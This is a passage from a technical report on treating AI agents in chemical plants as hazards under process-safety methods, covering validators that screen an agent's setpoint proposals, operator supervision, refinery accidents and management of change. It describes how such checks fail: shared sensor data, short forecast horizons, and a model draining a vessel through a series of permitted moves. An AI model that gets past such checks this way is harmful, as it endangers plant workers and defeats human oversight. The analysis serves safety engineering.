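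Nobody had tampered with Tank 912's faulty safeguards, but in 2017 attackers deliberately targeted the safety instrumented system of a refinery in Saudi Arabia. Their malware, known as Triton, could make a safety system stop working or work unsafely, according to a notice on the FBI's IC3 site. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* describes it as the first malware to target such a system directly. The attackers reached the safety controllers remotely over the network and tried to reprogram them. Some controllers detected an anomaly and shut the process down. Dark Reading, citing the US indictment, reported that the attack caused two emergency shutdowns.

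The refinery's safety system was independent of the process controls against ordinary faults. But an attacker with access to both could create a dangerous condition and disable the protection at the same moment, which would bring P(B | A) close to 1. The plant came to no harm because the safety controllers failed in the safe direction, as designed. However, a PFD derived from random hardware faults and yearly tests doesn't measure protection against this kind of attack. Chemical Processing's *What Happens When Malware Targets Process Safety Systems?* attributes the breach to multiple security lapses.

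Even an agent with no hostile intentions has a login, a network connection and the ability to write commands. Koelemij warns that somebody could manipulate an autonomous system into making unsafe decisions while it appears to work normally. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of security tests in which its AI models had acted on real outside systems. A check of independence therefore has to cover paths between the agent and the protection layers that do not appear on the plant drawings.

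To check for independence, an engineer can log in to the agent's server with the agent's account and list everything the account can read or change, including trip limits, alarm settings and the validator's rules. At Buncefield, everybody in the control room could change the alarm settings, although this apparently played no part in the accident. A data link that can only carry information out of the safety system is better evidence than a list of permissions, because somebody can change permissions in software.

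### Which layers remain for the reflux drum?

Whether a layer counts as independent depends on what started the sequence. The table below covers three ways the reflux drum could overfill, assuming that the high-level trip has its own sensor, the alarm uses the same level sensor as the controller, and the validator runs on the agent's server.

| Cause | Agent's response | Validator | Alarm and operator | High-level trip |
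|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillate pump stops | Counts, at most a factor of ten | Does not count; it has nothing to refuse | Counts | Counts |
| Level sensor sticks at a low reading | Does not count; same sensor | Does not count; same sensor | Does not count; same sensor | Counts |
| Agent raises the setpoint by mistake | Does not count | Does not count; same equipment | Counts, unless the agent can acknowledge the alarm | Counts |

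Suppose that the pump stops once a year, the sensor sticks once in ten years, and the agent makes its mistake once a year, the pessimistic default from the previous section. With 0.1 for the agent's response, 0.1 for the alarm and operator, and 0.02 for the trip, the three causes get past all their layers this often:

- Pump: 1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.0002 times a year
- Sensor: 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 times a year
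- Agent: 1 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 times a year

The total is 0.0042 per year, or about once in 240 years. Chambers (2020), in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, warns against calculating each cause on its own and designing for the worst one. Here the worst single cause gives 0.002 per year, less than half of the total.

The agent interface in OperAItor allowed the agent to acknowledge alarms. If the agent does so, the operator may never react to them, so a cautious analyst gives the alarm no credit in the first and third rows. The pump then contributes 0.002 and the agent 0.02, and the total rises to 0.024, or once in about 42 years. A designer might add this permission to keep the alarm list tidy, and could easily remove it, but it makes the accident almost six times as frequent.

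### Does a validator count as a layer?

Software that checks each of the agent's proposals before it reaches the plant looks like a protection layer, and Chambers's adaptation of LOPA includes a category of "algorithmic safeguards". *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) reports the most detailed test of such software.

Rosenthal used a simulated distillation column that separates two substances. Every five minutes, a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, proposed one purity target for the top product and one for the bottom product. The validator, which Rosenthal calls a gate, copied the current state of the column and ran the copy 30 minutes ahead with the proposed targets. It checked the copy against nine limits on purity, vessel contents, flows and valve range. If the copy broke a limit, the gate refused the proposal and kept the last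 target it had accepted.

Without the gate, the agent was good at one job and bad at another. When it had to bring the column to its targets from an unusual operating point, its error was about a third of that of a conventional model-based controller. When the feed was disturbed and the agent only had to hold the targets steady, its error was about ten times as large. A second model, Nemotron-3-Super, was also worse than the controller at holding steady, but by a factor of about two. (These are errors near the bad end of the range, at the 95th percentile.)

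Much of the trouble came from misunderstanding the target. In one scenario, DeepSeek treated the drifting product as its new target in 6 of 10 runs and followed it away from the specification. The gate reduced the 95th-percentile error from 11.5 to 0.77, but adding one line to the model's instructions prevented the drift in all ten runs without a gate.

Across 200 runs, the gate checked 1,839 proposals and rejected 590. The upper limit on the purity of the top product caused 534 of those rejections. The specification and the limit were both 0.99, so the gate treated an overshoot of less than a thousandth as a violation. At one operating point where the agent had behaved well, all 50 runs ended at the first decision because the gate rejected the specification itself and had no earlier target to revert to.

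Rosenthal also sorted the 590 refusals by their effect. In 318 cases, the gate replaced a harmful proposal with the specification. "Harmful" here means worse control of purity, not physical danger. In 221 cases, the gate refused the specification and replaced it with the same specification. The other 51 refusals ended the run.

The counts of 534 and 318 add up to 262 more than 590, so at least 262 of the 318 useful corrections must have come from the badly placed limit. Much of the gate's benefit was therefore accidental. Rosenthal recommends moving the specification slightly inside the limit, which should remove most of the pointless refusals but might also remove many of the useful ones. Rosenthal has not yet tested the change.

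For a LOPA, the proposals that the gate accepted matter more. In the scenario with the drifting product, the gate accepted the early proposals in every run because each one looked harmless for the next 30 minutes. By the time it refused one, the last accepted target had already drifted, so the gate held the column off specification and could not bring it back. Alhazmi's six-hour forecast was also too short to catch the stripper draining 6.9 hours after the agent's last action.

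Rosenthal reports that the gate intercepted 100% of the violations, but explains that this is true by construction because the gate's own forecasts determine what counts as a violation. An analyst therefore cannot use the figure to derive a probability of failure on demand (PFD). The gate also forecasts with a copy of the simulator that serves as the plant, so its model's only error is assuming that the feed will not change. A gate in a real refinery would have a model with errors nobody has noticed.

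*ADMITBench* covers more than the physical forecast. It is a framework for judging the actions that a language model proposes, by Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *ADMITBench*, a white paper from the company Refiant and Imperial College London. An action has to pass five checks:

- The record of the action is complete and valid.
- The evidence is current and consistent with the state of the plant.
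- The model understands the hazard well enough to justify the action, or hands the decision to someone else.
- The model has the authority to act, and the action follows the procedures.
- The predicted physical consequences are acceptable.

An action that fails any check gets no score, so a good forecast can't make up for missing authority. The plant's rules file also sets how far ahead the forecast must extend, and the model cannot shorten it. Holding, verifying and escalating count as proper actions when the evidence is poor.

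These rules would meet the auditability test quite well, because the same record always gets the same verdict. Misra and colleagues say that the framework is not a certified protection layer and does not replace HAZOP or LOPA. Each verdict depends on the plant file, so a wrong procedure or limit in that file leads to a wrong verdict every time. The first release has files for one reactor and one distillation column, both written within the project. Misra and colleagues report no results for any model.

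### When the agent and the validator share a simulator

A validator catches a bad proposal only if it has information the agent lacked or predicts the consequences more accurately. In Alhazmi's study, the agent's forecasts and the validator's came from the same simulation, so if the simulation omitted something like the unknown reaction at Moerdijk, both would miss it.

Shared data have the same effect. Suppose the level reading for the reflux drum freezes at 28 kmol while the drum contains 40 kmol. The agent concludes that there is room for more liquid and requests a setpoint of 32 kmol. A validator that starts its forecast from the same reading predicts a level of 32 kmol, below the trip at 45.37 kmol. In fact, the controller will hold back distillate to raise a level that is already too high. A better simulation would not help, because it would start from the same wrong reading.

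The formula for shared failures gives an idea of the cost. Let β be the fraction of the agent's dangerous proposals that come from a faulty reading or model that the validator also uses, and suppose that the validator misses one in a hundred of the others:

| β | Dangerous proposals that pass |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 50.5% |

This excellent validator can stop nine out of ten dangerous proposals only if β is no more than about 0.09. Nobody has measured β for a plant agent, and most published experiments could not have measured it. If the simulated plant has perfect sensors and the validator has a perfect copy of the plant, β is zero by design, so any PFD measured in that setup belongs in the top row of the table.

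A researcher could measure β by giving the plant and the validator slightly different models, adding frozen and biased sensors, and counting how many dangerous proposals get through. A company can reduce β by giving the validator a second level sensor, or a balance of the flows in and out of the drum, which would show within minutes that the frozen reading was wrong. Later versions of the gauging system at Buncefield could raise an alarm when the measured level did not match the filling data. Ideally, someone other than the agent's designers would write the validator's model.

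Until a company has such evidence, it should give the validator no credit as a protection layer. The plant should still use the validator because it can make the agent's mistakes less frequent, and the company can count any measured reduction when it estimates the frequency of the initiating event. A simple fixed limit can receive credit as a protection layer. If a separate controller rejects any level setpoint outside 27 to 33 kmol, and the agent's account cannot change that range, the limit passes all four tests for an extreme setpoint. A risk reduction factor of ten seems fair, since the limit would still be part of the ordinary control system. The limit does not prevent a bad sequence of permitted moves.

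### Hard-wired and passive safeguards

The cleanest way to keep protection separate from the AI, as Koelemij recommends, is to use safeguards that contain no software. A hard-wired trip, for example, connects a switch to a valve through relays. Passive safeguards, such as a fence or a bund (the wall around a storage tank), need no signal or moving parts.

Chambers's second scenario for the vehicle, in which a person steps into its path 0.1 times a year, shows the benefit. The layers are the anomaly detector (0.1), conventional laser scanners that force a stop (0.01), the redundant lidar (0.01) and a fence (0.1). Together they reduce the frequency to one collision in ten million years, against a target of one in a million. If the detector fails, the frequency still just meets the target, as in the first scenario, but here none of the remaining layers needs an operator. The scanners and the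 lidar both use lasers, though, so they may not be completely independent.

Buncefield shows that such equipment can't be trusted just because it is simple. The high-level switch was independent of the gauge's software, but it did not work because its padlock was missing. The bunds, which were plain concrete walls, also failed. Three of them had no waterstops, the strips that seal the joints between slabs. The fire destroyed the sealant, and fuel and firewater leaked into the groundwater. Staff had seen one of these bunds leak before the accident, despite the claim in the site's safety report that the bunds met the industry codes.

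For the reflux drum, the choices compare as follows:

| Safeguard | How the agent could affect it | What else could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Validator with a simulation | Shared readings or model; harm that appears after the forecast ends | Wrong rules; enforcement left off after a test |
| Trip in a programmable safety controller | Only through a network path or a permission that nobody noticed | Attack; wrong limit; hidden fault |
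| Hard-wired trip | Only by causing frequent trips | Faulty test; missing part |
| Relief valve | Only by causing frequent demands | Closed isolation valve; useless against a leak |
| Bund | Not at all | Leaking joints; does not hold vapour |

Safeguards without software are also inflexible, which is mostly an advantage in a protection layer. A hard-wired trip acts at the same level whatever is happening elsewhere in the plant, and changing that level requires a technician to adjust it by hand.

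Koelemij adds that process safety engineers prefer to remove or reduce a hazard before they add layers against it, and that AI safety has few equivalents of this approach. For example, a drum twice as large, with its limits scaled to match, would take twice as long to reach the high-level trip after the distillate pump fails. That would give a slow agent more time, but the drum would also hold twice as much flammable liquid. Narrowing the agent's permitted range provides some extra time without the extra liquid, so a company should try that first.

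The hidden leak of 50 kmol an hour, which neither level trip detects, is still the hardest case. A 30-cubic-metre bund would take about eight hours to fill at that rate, regardless of the agent's estimate of the leak. The bund would not stop the vapour, which at Buncefield formed a cloud about 360 metres across. To stop the vapour, the drum needs gas detectors wired to a shutdown valve that the agent cannot reopen.

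## Can operators still serve as a protection layer?

The LOPA for the reflux drum counted an operator who responds to an alarm as a protection layer with a failure probability of 0.1. This conventional figure means that the operator misses the alarm, does the wrong thing or acts too late one time in ten. Plants rely heavily on this credit because the alarm and the operator are already there, so it costs almost nothing.

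The credit depends on four conditions:

- The alarm is clear, so the operator notices it and knows what it refers to.
- The operator knows what to do, preferably from a written and practised procedure.
- Enough time remains to notice, decide and act, and for the plant to respond.
- The operator's information does not depend on whatever started the sequence.

If one of these conditions isn't met, the true probability of failure may be much closer to 1 than to 0.1. BP's guidance on overfilled vessels had similar conditions, according to the US Chemical Safety Board's accident report *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024). The high-level alarm had to be independent, and the operator's response counted only if there was enough time for it.

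### Three overfilled vessels

A thunderstorm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales on the morning of 24 July 1994. A control valve was shut although the control system showed it as open, and liquid kept flowing into a vessel but could not leave it. The liquid eventually escaped through the relief system and the flare drum, and the vapour exploded early in the afternoon, injuring 26 people. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms, one every 2.4 seconds. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists the excessive number of alarms among the failings, along with displays that gave no overview of the process and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down.

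At BP's refinery in Texas City, the operators had too few alarms. On 23 March 2005 they were restarting a 52-metre distillation tower whose level meter covered only a short span near the bottom. CSB's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) describes how the high-level alarm sounded at 3:09 a.m., while the night shift was filling the tower, and stayed on until the accident. A second, separate alarm, set slightly higher, should also have sounded but never did. Operators normally filled the tower above the first alarm's level, so the day shift learned nothing new from that alarm being on.

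The day shift resumed feeding the tower at 9:51 a.m. with the outlet valve closed. As the tower filled and warmed, the level reading slowly fell, which the board operator (who runs the unit from the control room) also thought was normal. By 1:04 p.m. the display showed 2.4 metres of liquid, but the tower contained 48 metres. Ten minutes later, liquid spilled into the overhead pipe and the relief valves opened. The explosion at 1:20 killed 15 people and injured 180. Hundreds of alarms went off at that moment, including the one for the drum that had just overflowed.

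The accident at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, on 20 September 2022 began with an upset the night before. A pipe broke in the morning, so the operators shut down one unit and bypassed another, the coker gas plant. A crude oil column upstream kept running badly. Its pressure opened relief valves at least 11 times during the day, but those at an afternoon review meeting saw no need to shut it down.

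At 4:56 p.m. the new shift removed all the light crude from the column's feed. The drum at the top of the column began to fill with naphtha, a light flammable liquid, and its only open outlet was already at full capacity. At 5:41 a board operator opened a valve to the idle coker gas plant. One operator later recalled the reasoning: "Even though it's down, we can store the feed in there." By 6:09 the naphtha had filled a tower there and was running through the open bypass into the fuel gas drum, which normally supplies gas to the refinery's furnaces.

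The fuel gas drum's high-level alarm came on at 6:10. The board operator radioed the outside operators six or seven minutes later, after the console had received 55 alarms. Naphtha reached the first furnace at 6:20. The outside operators were draining the drum, which they believed contained a water-based solution, as it had before. Two of them, the brothers Ben and Max Morrissey, finally drained it onto the ground. The vapour ignited at 6:46 and killed them both. At 7:04 a board operator realised where the naphtha was coming from and closed the valve.

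| Condition | Milford Haven | Texas City | Toledo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear alarm | 275 alarms in 11 minutes | One alarm on for ten hours; the second silent | 3,712 alarms in 12 hours |
| Known action | No overview to show what was wrong | Written procedure, which past startups had mostly departed from | No procedure for a high level in the fuel gas drum |
| Enough time | Hours | Nearly three and a half hours after filling resumed | 39 minutes from opening the valve, but 10 from the drum alarm |
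| Independent information | Shut valve shown as open | Wrong level reading; sight glass too dirty to read | One level meter misread the lighter liquid |

The operators at Milford Haven and Texas City had plenty of time to respond. At Toledo, the ten minutes after the drum alarm might have been enough if someone had known to close the valve. Draining the drum by the safe route could not keep up, because the closed line to the flare could take about 9,800 barrels a day and more than 18,700 were coming in.

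### Does 0.1 survive these accidents?

Three accidents don't show that a failure probability of 0.1 is wrong. A layer with that probability should fail one time in ten, and investigators mostly see the failures. The same overflow had happened at Toledo in November 2019, but the operators closed the valve before any naphtha reached the furnaces.

The trouble is that the failures are not spread evenly. Industry guidance commonly defines an alarm flood as more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes, and the alarm standard ISA 18.2 recommends that a system spend less than about 1% of its time in flood. Suppose an operator fails one time in ten in quiet conditions and nine times in ten during a flood (the second figure is an assumption). If f is the fraction of dangerous alarms that arrive during a flood, the failure probability is

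P = 0.9f + 0.1(1 − f)

If dangerous alarms arrived at random, f would be 0.01 and P would be 0.108, so the usual credit for operator response would be acceptable. But the upset that makes an alarm dangerous also sets off other alarms, so f is higher. If f is 0.5, P rises to 0.5.

A monthly average hides this because, as CSB points out, 1% of a month is about seven hours, and all of them could fall in a single shift. The Toledo console met BP's target in January and February 2022, but on the day of the accident, 69% of its ten-minute periods were alarm floods. CSB reports that the refinery's new owner has since begun measuring alarm floods daily as well as monthly and reviewing every console that exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes.

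Toledo also shows how an operator's ordinary tools can weaken this protection layer. As the coker gas plant tower filled, a board operator temporarily silenced its two high-level alarms. The system allowed this, and it is a normal way to deal with nuisance alarms. The refinery might have had an interlock there to close the naphtha valve on high level, but the design team may have deleted it in 2016 because a generic LOPA called only for a relief valve. The relief valve protected the tower from bursting but did not stop liquid from leaving through the side.

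### From operating the plant to supervising an agent

The operators in these accidents had at least taken the decisive actions themselves. An operator supervising an agent has to notice that the agent has made a mistake, work out which action was wrong, and take over.

Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* describes the operator's position in an automated plant. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts they could not work out how to automate. The operator is supposed to watch the automatic system, but people's attention to a display on which little happens fades within about half an hour. If the computer decides better or faster than the operator can, the operator also cannot check each decision as it is made.

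Operators also lose skill when they get less practice. At the plant with 12 disturbances a year, four crews working in rotation, as they did at Texas City, would each handle about three a year without an agent. If an agent handles nine out of ten, 1.2 a year are left, and each crew gets one about every three years and four months. Those will tend to be the hardest ones, because the agent has failed at them. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training operators.

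Even without AI, operators at the Toledo refinery often qualified to run the crude unit with minimal experience of upsets, and they had no simulator of the column to practise on. An agent would make such gaps harder to see, because a crew that has not handled an upset for three years looks the same as one that handled an upset last month.

Bainbridge also warned that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. The reflux drum with a leak of 50 kmol an hour is an example, since the controller holds the level steady. An agent can compensate further by cutting throughput or adjusting a second setpoint. Each correction keeps alarms from sounding and removes a sign the operator might have used.

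A slow series of plausible actions is probably the worst case for a supervisor. When GLM-5.2 drained the stripper with five permitted actions, a human supervisor would have had hours to step in, but little reason to object if they checked each action separately. LOPA gives credit for an operator's response to an alarm, so if no alarm sounds until the vessel is nearly empty, the operator gets no credit for the hours before it.

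A company could create such an alarm by adding up how far the agent has moved the plant's setpoints from the last state a person approved, and alerting the operator when the total passes a limit. The limit would be somewhat arbitrary, and a low one would produce nuisance alarms, but the alarm would at least make the operator look at the series of changes as a whole.

Shift changes make the supervisor's job harder. The night crew at Toledo did not know that the day crew had closed a valve at the bottom of the coker gas plant tower. The closed valve made the tower overflow sooner. At Texas City, the logbook entry left for the day crew was "Brought in some raff to unit, to pack raff with." An agent would keep a far better record, but the incoming operator would still have to read it, and 12 hours of an agent's decisions could be a long document.

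### How well do people supervise plant AI?

A LOPA needs the fraction of an agent's dangerous moves that operators catch in time. Alhazmi's study had no human operators, so it cannot provide this figure. For the same reason, even its pilot of a gate to block unneeded actions doesn't show whether a person would have coped after a handover.

Accounts from working plants are at best suggestive about whether operators would catch an AI's mistakes. Operators at Yokkaichi phoned to ask whether they could stop the AI, which shows that they were watching it but were unsure of their authority. The AI turned out to be right, so the episode doesn't show whether they would have caught a mistake. Counting the proposals they refused during the earlier six-month review, and then judging which refusals were correct, would be a reasonable start on measuring how often operators catch mistakes. It would still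 overstate their performance as supervisors, because they typed in each accepted command themselves during the review, which takes more attention than watching the AI issue commands.

Until somebody has measured this for a similar agent and a similar control room, 0.1 is a figure borrowed from a different job.

### A time budget

A company can check the condition on time without any psychology. The time left for the operator is

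time left = time from alarm to trip − agent's time − time to understand − time to act

Suppose the distillate pump of the reflux drum stops and its alarm sounds at once. The agent takes one minute to collect its abnormal samples and two to decide, which is quick compared with the 6.75 minutes of the slowest combination in OperAItor. It starts the spare pump and checks the flow and level for five minutes, as the worksheet requires. It finds that no liquid is moving and calls the operator, eight minutes after the alarm.

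The operator now has to find out what the agent tried, why it did not work, and whether it changed anything else. We assume this takes five minutes, which is optimistic in an alarm flood. Bainbridge mentions process operators who came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant. We allow two more minutes for the action itself. The last column shows the time left if the operator can skip the investigation and carry out a fixed response.

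| Drum contents when the pump stops | Alarm to trip | Left when the agent calls | Left after understanding and acting | Left with a fixed response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 kmol | 24 min | 16 min | 9 min | 14 min |
| 28 kmol | 14 min | 6 min | 1 min too late | 4 min |
| 33 kmol | 10 min | 2 min | 5 min too late | None to spare |
| 40 kmol | 4.4 min | Already tripped | – | – |

At the usual level of 28 kmol, the operator is just too late. At 33 kmol, the top of the range that was supposed to guarantee ten minutes' warning, the agent uses up most of the warning time before the operator hears about the problem. For a pump stop, the earlier LOPA multiplied a failure probability of 0.1 for the agent by 0.1 for the operator. If the operator can only start after the agent has failed, and then has too little time, the operator's failure probability becomes 1. The sequence then gets past all its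 protection layers 0.002 times a year instead of 0.0002.

Giving the agent a deadline is more practical than having the operator start at the same time as the agent. The alarm reaches both, so starting together would give the operator all 14 minutes, but the operator may then leave the pump to the agent, as in the STPA scenario. At 28 kmol the operator needs seven of the 14 minutes, so the agent has to succeed or hand over within the first seven. That leaves the agent four minutes for its check instead of five.

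A fixed response saves more time than a faster agent would. For the drum, the operator might switch the agent off, set the level to 30 kmol, start the spare pump, and shut down if the level is still rising two minutes later. The operator does not need to know why the agent acted as it did. The study team has to test the response against every state the plant could be in, because at Longford restarting the pumps was right in the morning but disastrous at midday. The team also has to specify when operators should stop trying to recover and shut down. After the accident at Toledo, the refinery adopted a procedure that tells operators to shut the crude column down if excessive pressure persists. On the day of the accident, that decision had been left to a meeting.

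### Would an agent have done better?

The operators failed in all three accidents, and an agent has some advantages over them. It can read every alarm and does not get tired after 12 hours.

Toledo offers the best case for using an agent to help operators interpret alarms. Between 5:30 and 6:45 p.m. the console announced 765 alarms. The most frequent was for high flow from the coker gas plant to the fuel gas drum, which went off 22 times in one minute at 6:30. That alarm showed where the naphtha was coming from, but CSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it. An agent could have connected it with the valve opened at 5:41. It might also have noticed the gas detector beside the drum, which reached 100% of the lower flammable limit at 6:39, seven minutes before the fire. Someone had inadvertently disabled the detector's alarm in the control room, but the reading was still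 on the console.

At Texas City, a little arithmetic would have been enough. At 10:10 a.m. the instruments showed 20,000 barrels a day entering the tower and 4,100 leaving. The outflow was false, but even with it the tower was gaining 15,900 barrels a day, or about 105 cubic metres an hour. The tower's cross-section is 11.4 square metres, so the level should have been rising by about 9 metres an hour. The level meter showed it falling. (With no outflow the rate is 11.6 metres an hour, which fits CSB's estimate of 20 metres of liquid at 11:16.)

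None of this needs a language model, though. A few lines of ordinary code can subtract one flow from another, and CSB recommended a display of that kind after Texas City. At Toledo, a short delay before an alarm could repeat would have removed much of the alarm flood, since six alarms made up 47% of it. The refinery has since limited how far the naphtha valve can open and installed an automatic drain. CSB's first recommendation to the refinery was automatic protection against overfilling, which does not depend on a person or an AI understanding the situation.

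An agent would also have had some of the same bad information as the operators. One of the fuel gas drum's two level meters stuck at about 67% because it was calibrated for a denser liquid than naphtha. The other read correctly, but the plant's data archive was not storing its readings, so an agent that took its data from the archive would have had only the stuck meter's readings. An agent might also propose sending surplus naphtha to an idle plant with room in it. That move solved the problem in the drum everybody was watching, so a validator that forecast only that drum would have approved it.

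There is therefore a quite strong case for using an agent to advise operators, but a weak one for using it to replace them. A message such as "the naphtha is coming from the coker gas plant; close this valve" replaces a flood of alarms with one alarm that has a known action. In principle, the operator is no worse off if the agent is wrong or silent, but in practice they may stop looking for other explanations, and this effect may not be small.

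A trial with real crews on a plant simulator could settle much of this. It would compare crews with ordinary alarms, crews with well-designed alarms and a mass-balance display, crews with an agent's advice, crews supervising an agent that acts, and the agent alone. The fair comparison for the agent is with the better alarms, because a company ought to fix a console like Toledo's whether or not it uses an agent. Some scenarios would need to include frozen sensors, and some would need to include wrong advice from the agent, without the crew knowing which ones.

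Testing a crew takes a manageable number of runs. Showing with 95% confidence that a crew fails less than one time in ten takes 29 independent runs without a failure. Reliably distinguishing a 30% failure rate from a 10% one takes about 60 runs in each group. The runs would take many control-room hours, but they are far fewer than the thousands of trials needed to show that an agent has a low failure rate.

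The runs with wrong advice matter most for a LOPA. If crews stop nine out of ten sequences when the advice is good and five out of ten when it is bad, the analyst should use a failure probability of 0.1 for a failed pump that the agent has diagnosed correctly and 0.5 for a sequence that the agent itself started. To replace the operator altogether, a company would have to show that the agent alone does at least as well as a well-equipped crew, including on faults that neither has seen before. Replacing the operator would also remove the one person in the control room who can decide to switch the agent off.

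## Does the study stay valid when the model or the plant changes?

A hazard study describes a plant and an agent as they were when the team met. If the company later installs a different model or a bigger pump, the study may no longer describe what is running. Chemical companies have a formal procedure for this, called management of change, which requires a review before any alteration.

### Which changes need a review?

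*Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, from the US workplace safety regulator OSHA, requires companies to have written procedures for changes to process chemicals, technology, equipment and operating procedures. Before each change, a company must consider the technical basis, the effect on safety and health, any new operating instructions, how long the change will last and who must authorise it. It must also inform and train the affected workers before start-up.

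The exception is a "replacement in kind", which OSHA defines as a replacement that satisfies the design specification. A new valve of the same size, material and pressure rating qualifies. The exception works here because the specification covers nearly everything that matters about a valve. A specification for a language model might cover answer format and response time, and a newer version could meet it but still intervene more often than the old one. The model configurations in Alhazmi's study shared one interface and one validator, yet some made far more needless interventions than others. A new model version should therefore not count as a replacement in kind unless the specification also covers behaviour, and nobody yet knows how to write such a specification in full.

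Under OSHA's *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)*, operators may adjust the plant within its established limits, but operating outside them requires a review. By this test, an agent that raises the reflux drum's level from 28 to 32 kmol is engaged in normal operation, but an engineer who lets the agent go up to 40 kmol is making a change to the plant. The guidance counts "computer program revisions and changes in alarms and interlocks" as equipment changes. It also covers temporary changes, which need a time limit and a check that everything has returned to its original state. A checklist may be enough for a minor, well-understood change, but a complex one may need a hazard evaluation, with approval from the operations, maintenance and safety departments.

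The American rule requires a team to update and revalidate the hazard analysis at least every five years, but it does not require a new HAZOP after every change. In between, the company must carry out a pre-startup safety review if a modification is significant enough to alter the plant's process safety information. That information includes safe limits, relief systems and interlocks, but not ordinary control software. A company could therefore replace the model behind an agent without triggering this review, unless it had chosen to include the agent in the process safety information. The review is also poorly timed for updating an agent in a running plant, because it has to take place before hazardous chemicals enter the process, and a running plant already contains them.

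### Institute, West Virginia, 2008

The Bayer CropScience plant at Institute made methomyl, an insecticide. The plant burned its waste liquid as fuel, but first had to destroy the methomyl left in it, using a vessel called the residue treater. Operators were supposed to part-fill the vessel with clean solvent and heat it to 135 °C before letting any waste in. The hot solvent then diluted the methomyl and broke it down as fast as it arrived. In a cold vessel, methomyl would accumulate and could later decompose all at once. Interlocks kept the feed valve shut until the vessel was hot and its contents were circulating.

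During a shutdown in the summer of 2008, Bayer replaced a corroded vessel with a stainless steel one and installed a new control system. According to the Chemical Safety Board's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011), the new vessel had gone through management of change and played no part in the explosion that followed.

The control system caused far more trouble. Operators were using an unapproved draft procedure, marked as in review since November 2007, that lacked operating details for the new system. The old system had shown the level in a vessel as a percentage, and the new one showed a total quantity. Operators stuck conversion charts to the console, but some had not been made yet. The solvent ratio also had a different number in the new system, and one operator told the investigators that "we were pretty much guessing". Bayer had formally trained the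 operators on the same make of control system in a neighbouring unit, and managers assumed this experience would carry over.

Staff began the restart before they had finished checking the equipment. A missing valve and a broken one upset the balance of solvents, so the methomyl stayed dissolved instead of forming crystals. Operators found no crystals and concluded that the unit was not making methomyl. Laboratory samples showed up to eight times the permitted concentration, but staff did not review the results. The waste stream, which normally contained about 22% methomyl, reached as much as 40%.

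At about 4 a.m. on 28 August, an operator opened the feed valve by hand, and waste began to trickle into the cold, nearly empty residue treater. Operators had bypassed the temperature interlock, and programmers had left the circulation interlock bypassed. The night shift did not tell the day shift that the vessel was filling. Circulation began at 6:14 p.m., and the temperature soon started to rise. The heater's steam valve was shut and the heat came from the decomposing chemicals, but the operator at the console thought the heater was working. The high-pressure alarm sounded at about 10:25. Two operators went to check the vent, and at 10:33 the vessel exploded. One of them died at the scene and the other 41 days later.

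Bayer carried out its pre-startup safety review mostly as a checklist. The reviewers answered "yes" to a question about whether operating procedures were adequate, although nobody had revised them for the new control system. The staff also skipped a trial run with solvent alone. That run would have filled the vessel properly and probably revealed the closed steam valve.

Better management of change might not have been enough, though, because the hazard study was already wrong. The 2005 HAZOP team had assumed that the interlocks would be active and that operators followed the procedures, but some operators had become used to bypassing the temperature interlock at start-up because the heater could only reach about 130 °C. The team covered 37 nodes in 12 days of about six hours each, or just under two hours a node, and recorded a high concentration of residue in the feed as having "no consequence".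 Anyone who compared the new control system with that study could have found the system acceptable. The Chemical Safety Board therefore recommended that Bayer validate every assumption in its hazard studies, including whether someone might deliberately bypass a safeguard.

### Changes to the agent alone

A company can change an agent without touching the plant. Some changes happen without the company's knowledge, whereas Bayer's staff knew they had a new control system. The table below lists six changes to agents. OSHA wrote its rule in 1992, so the third column is an interpretation based on the guidance about computer programs and on OSHA's *Examples of Changes that Should Be Considered for Inclusion*, which lists computerised systems and operating procedures.

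| What changes | Example | Does it count under existing practice? | Proportionate retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Provider replaces the model with a newer one | Yes, as a program revision | All test scenarios; worksheet rows caused by the model's behaviour; a period of advice only |
| Provider settings | Lower reasoning effort, a new content filter or slower servers | Yes, but a company may never hear of a change the provider makes | All scenarios for effort or filters; a response-time test for servers |
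| Prompt | Engineer adds a sentence about when to intervene | Yes, as a program or procedure, though it looks like editing a document | All scenarios, because one sentence can affect any decision |
| Tools | Agent gains a command to start a compressor | Yes; it adds control authority | New HAZOP rows for the command; a test of permissions; all scenarios |
| Retrieved documents | Plant revises a procedure, but the agent still finds the old copy | The new procedure counts; a change to the search software could easily escape review | A check of what the agent retrieves; scenarios that depend on the document |
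| Data summary | Level appears in kmol where it used to be a percentage | Yes, though a plant may dismiss it as a display change | A comparison with the instruments, including units and missing values; all scenarios |

Even small changes to the prompt or the data summary deserve scrutiny. Adding one field to the summary fixed the wrong product grade in Alhazmi's study, and adding one line to the prompt stopped Rosenthal's agent from following a drifting target. Both edits helped, but an equally small edit could make an agent worse. For example, a sentence added to stop needless interventions may also make the agent slow to start a spare pump.

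Provider settings are the hardest to control. The only trip by Claude Sonnet 5 in the Tennessee Eastman runs came at low reasoning effort. One trip doesn't prove that the setting caused it, but a company would be unwise to let a provider adjust reasoning effort overnight to save money. A company can avoid silent changes by running an open-weight model on its own computers. If it rents a model, the contract should fix the version and settings and require notice before the provider withdraws them. The contract should also keep the old version available for a while so that the company can reverse a temporary change.

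### How much retesting is enough?

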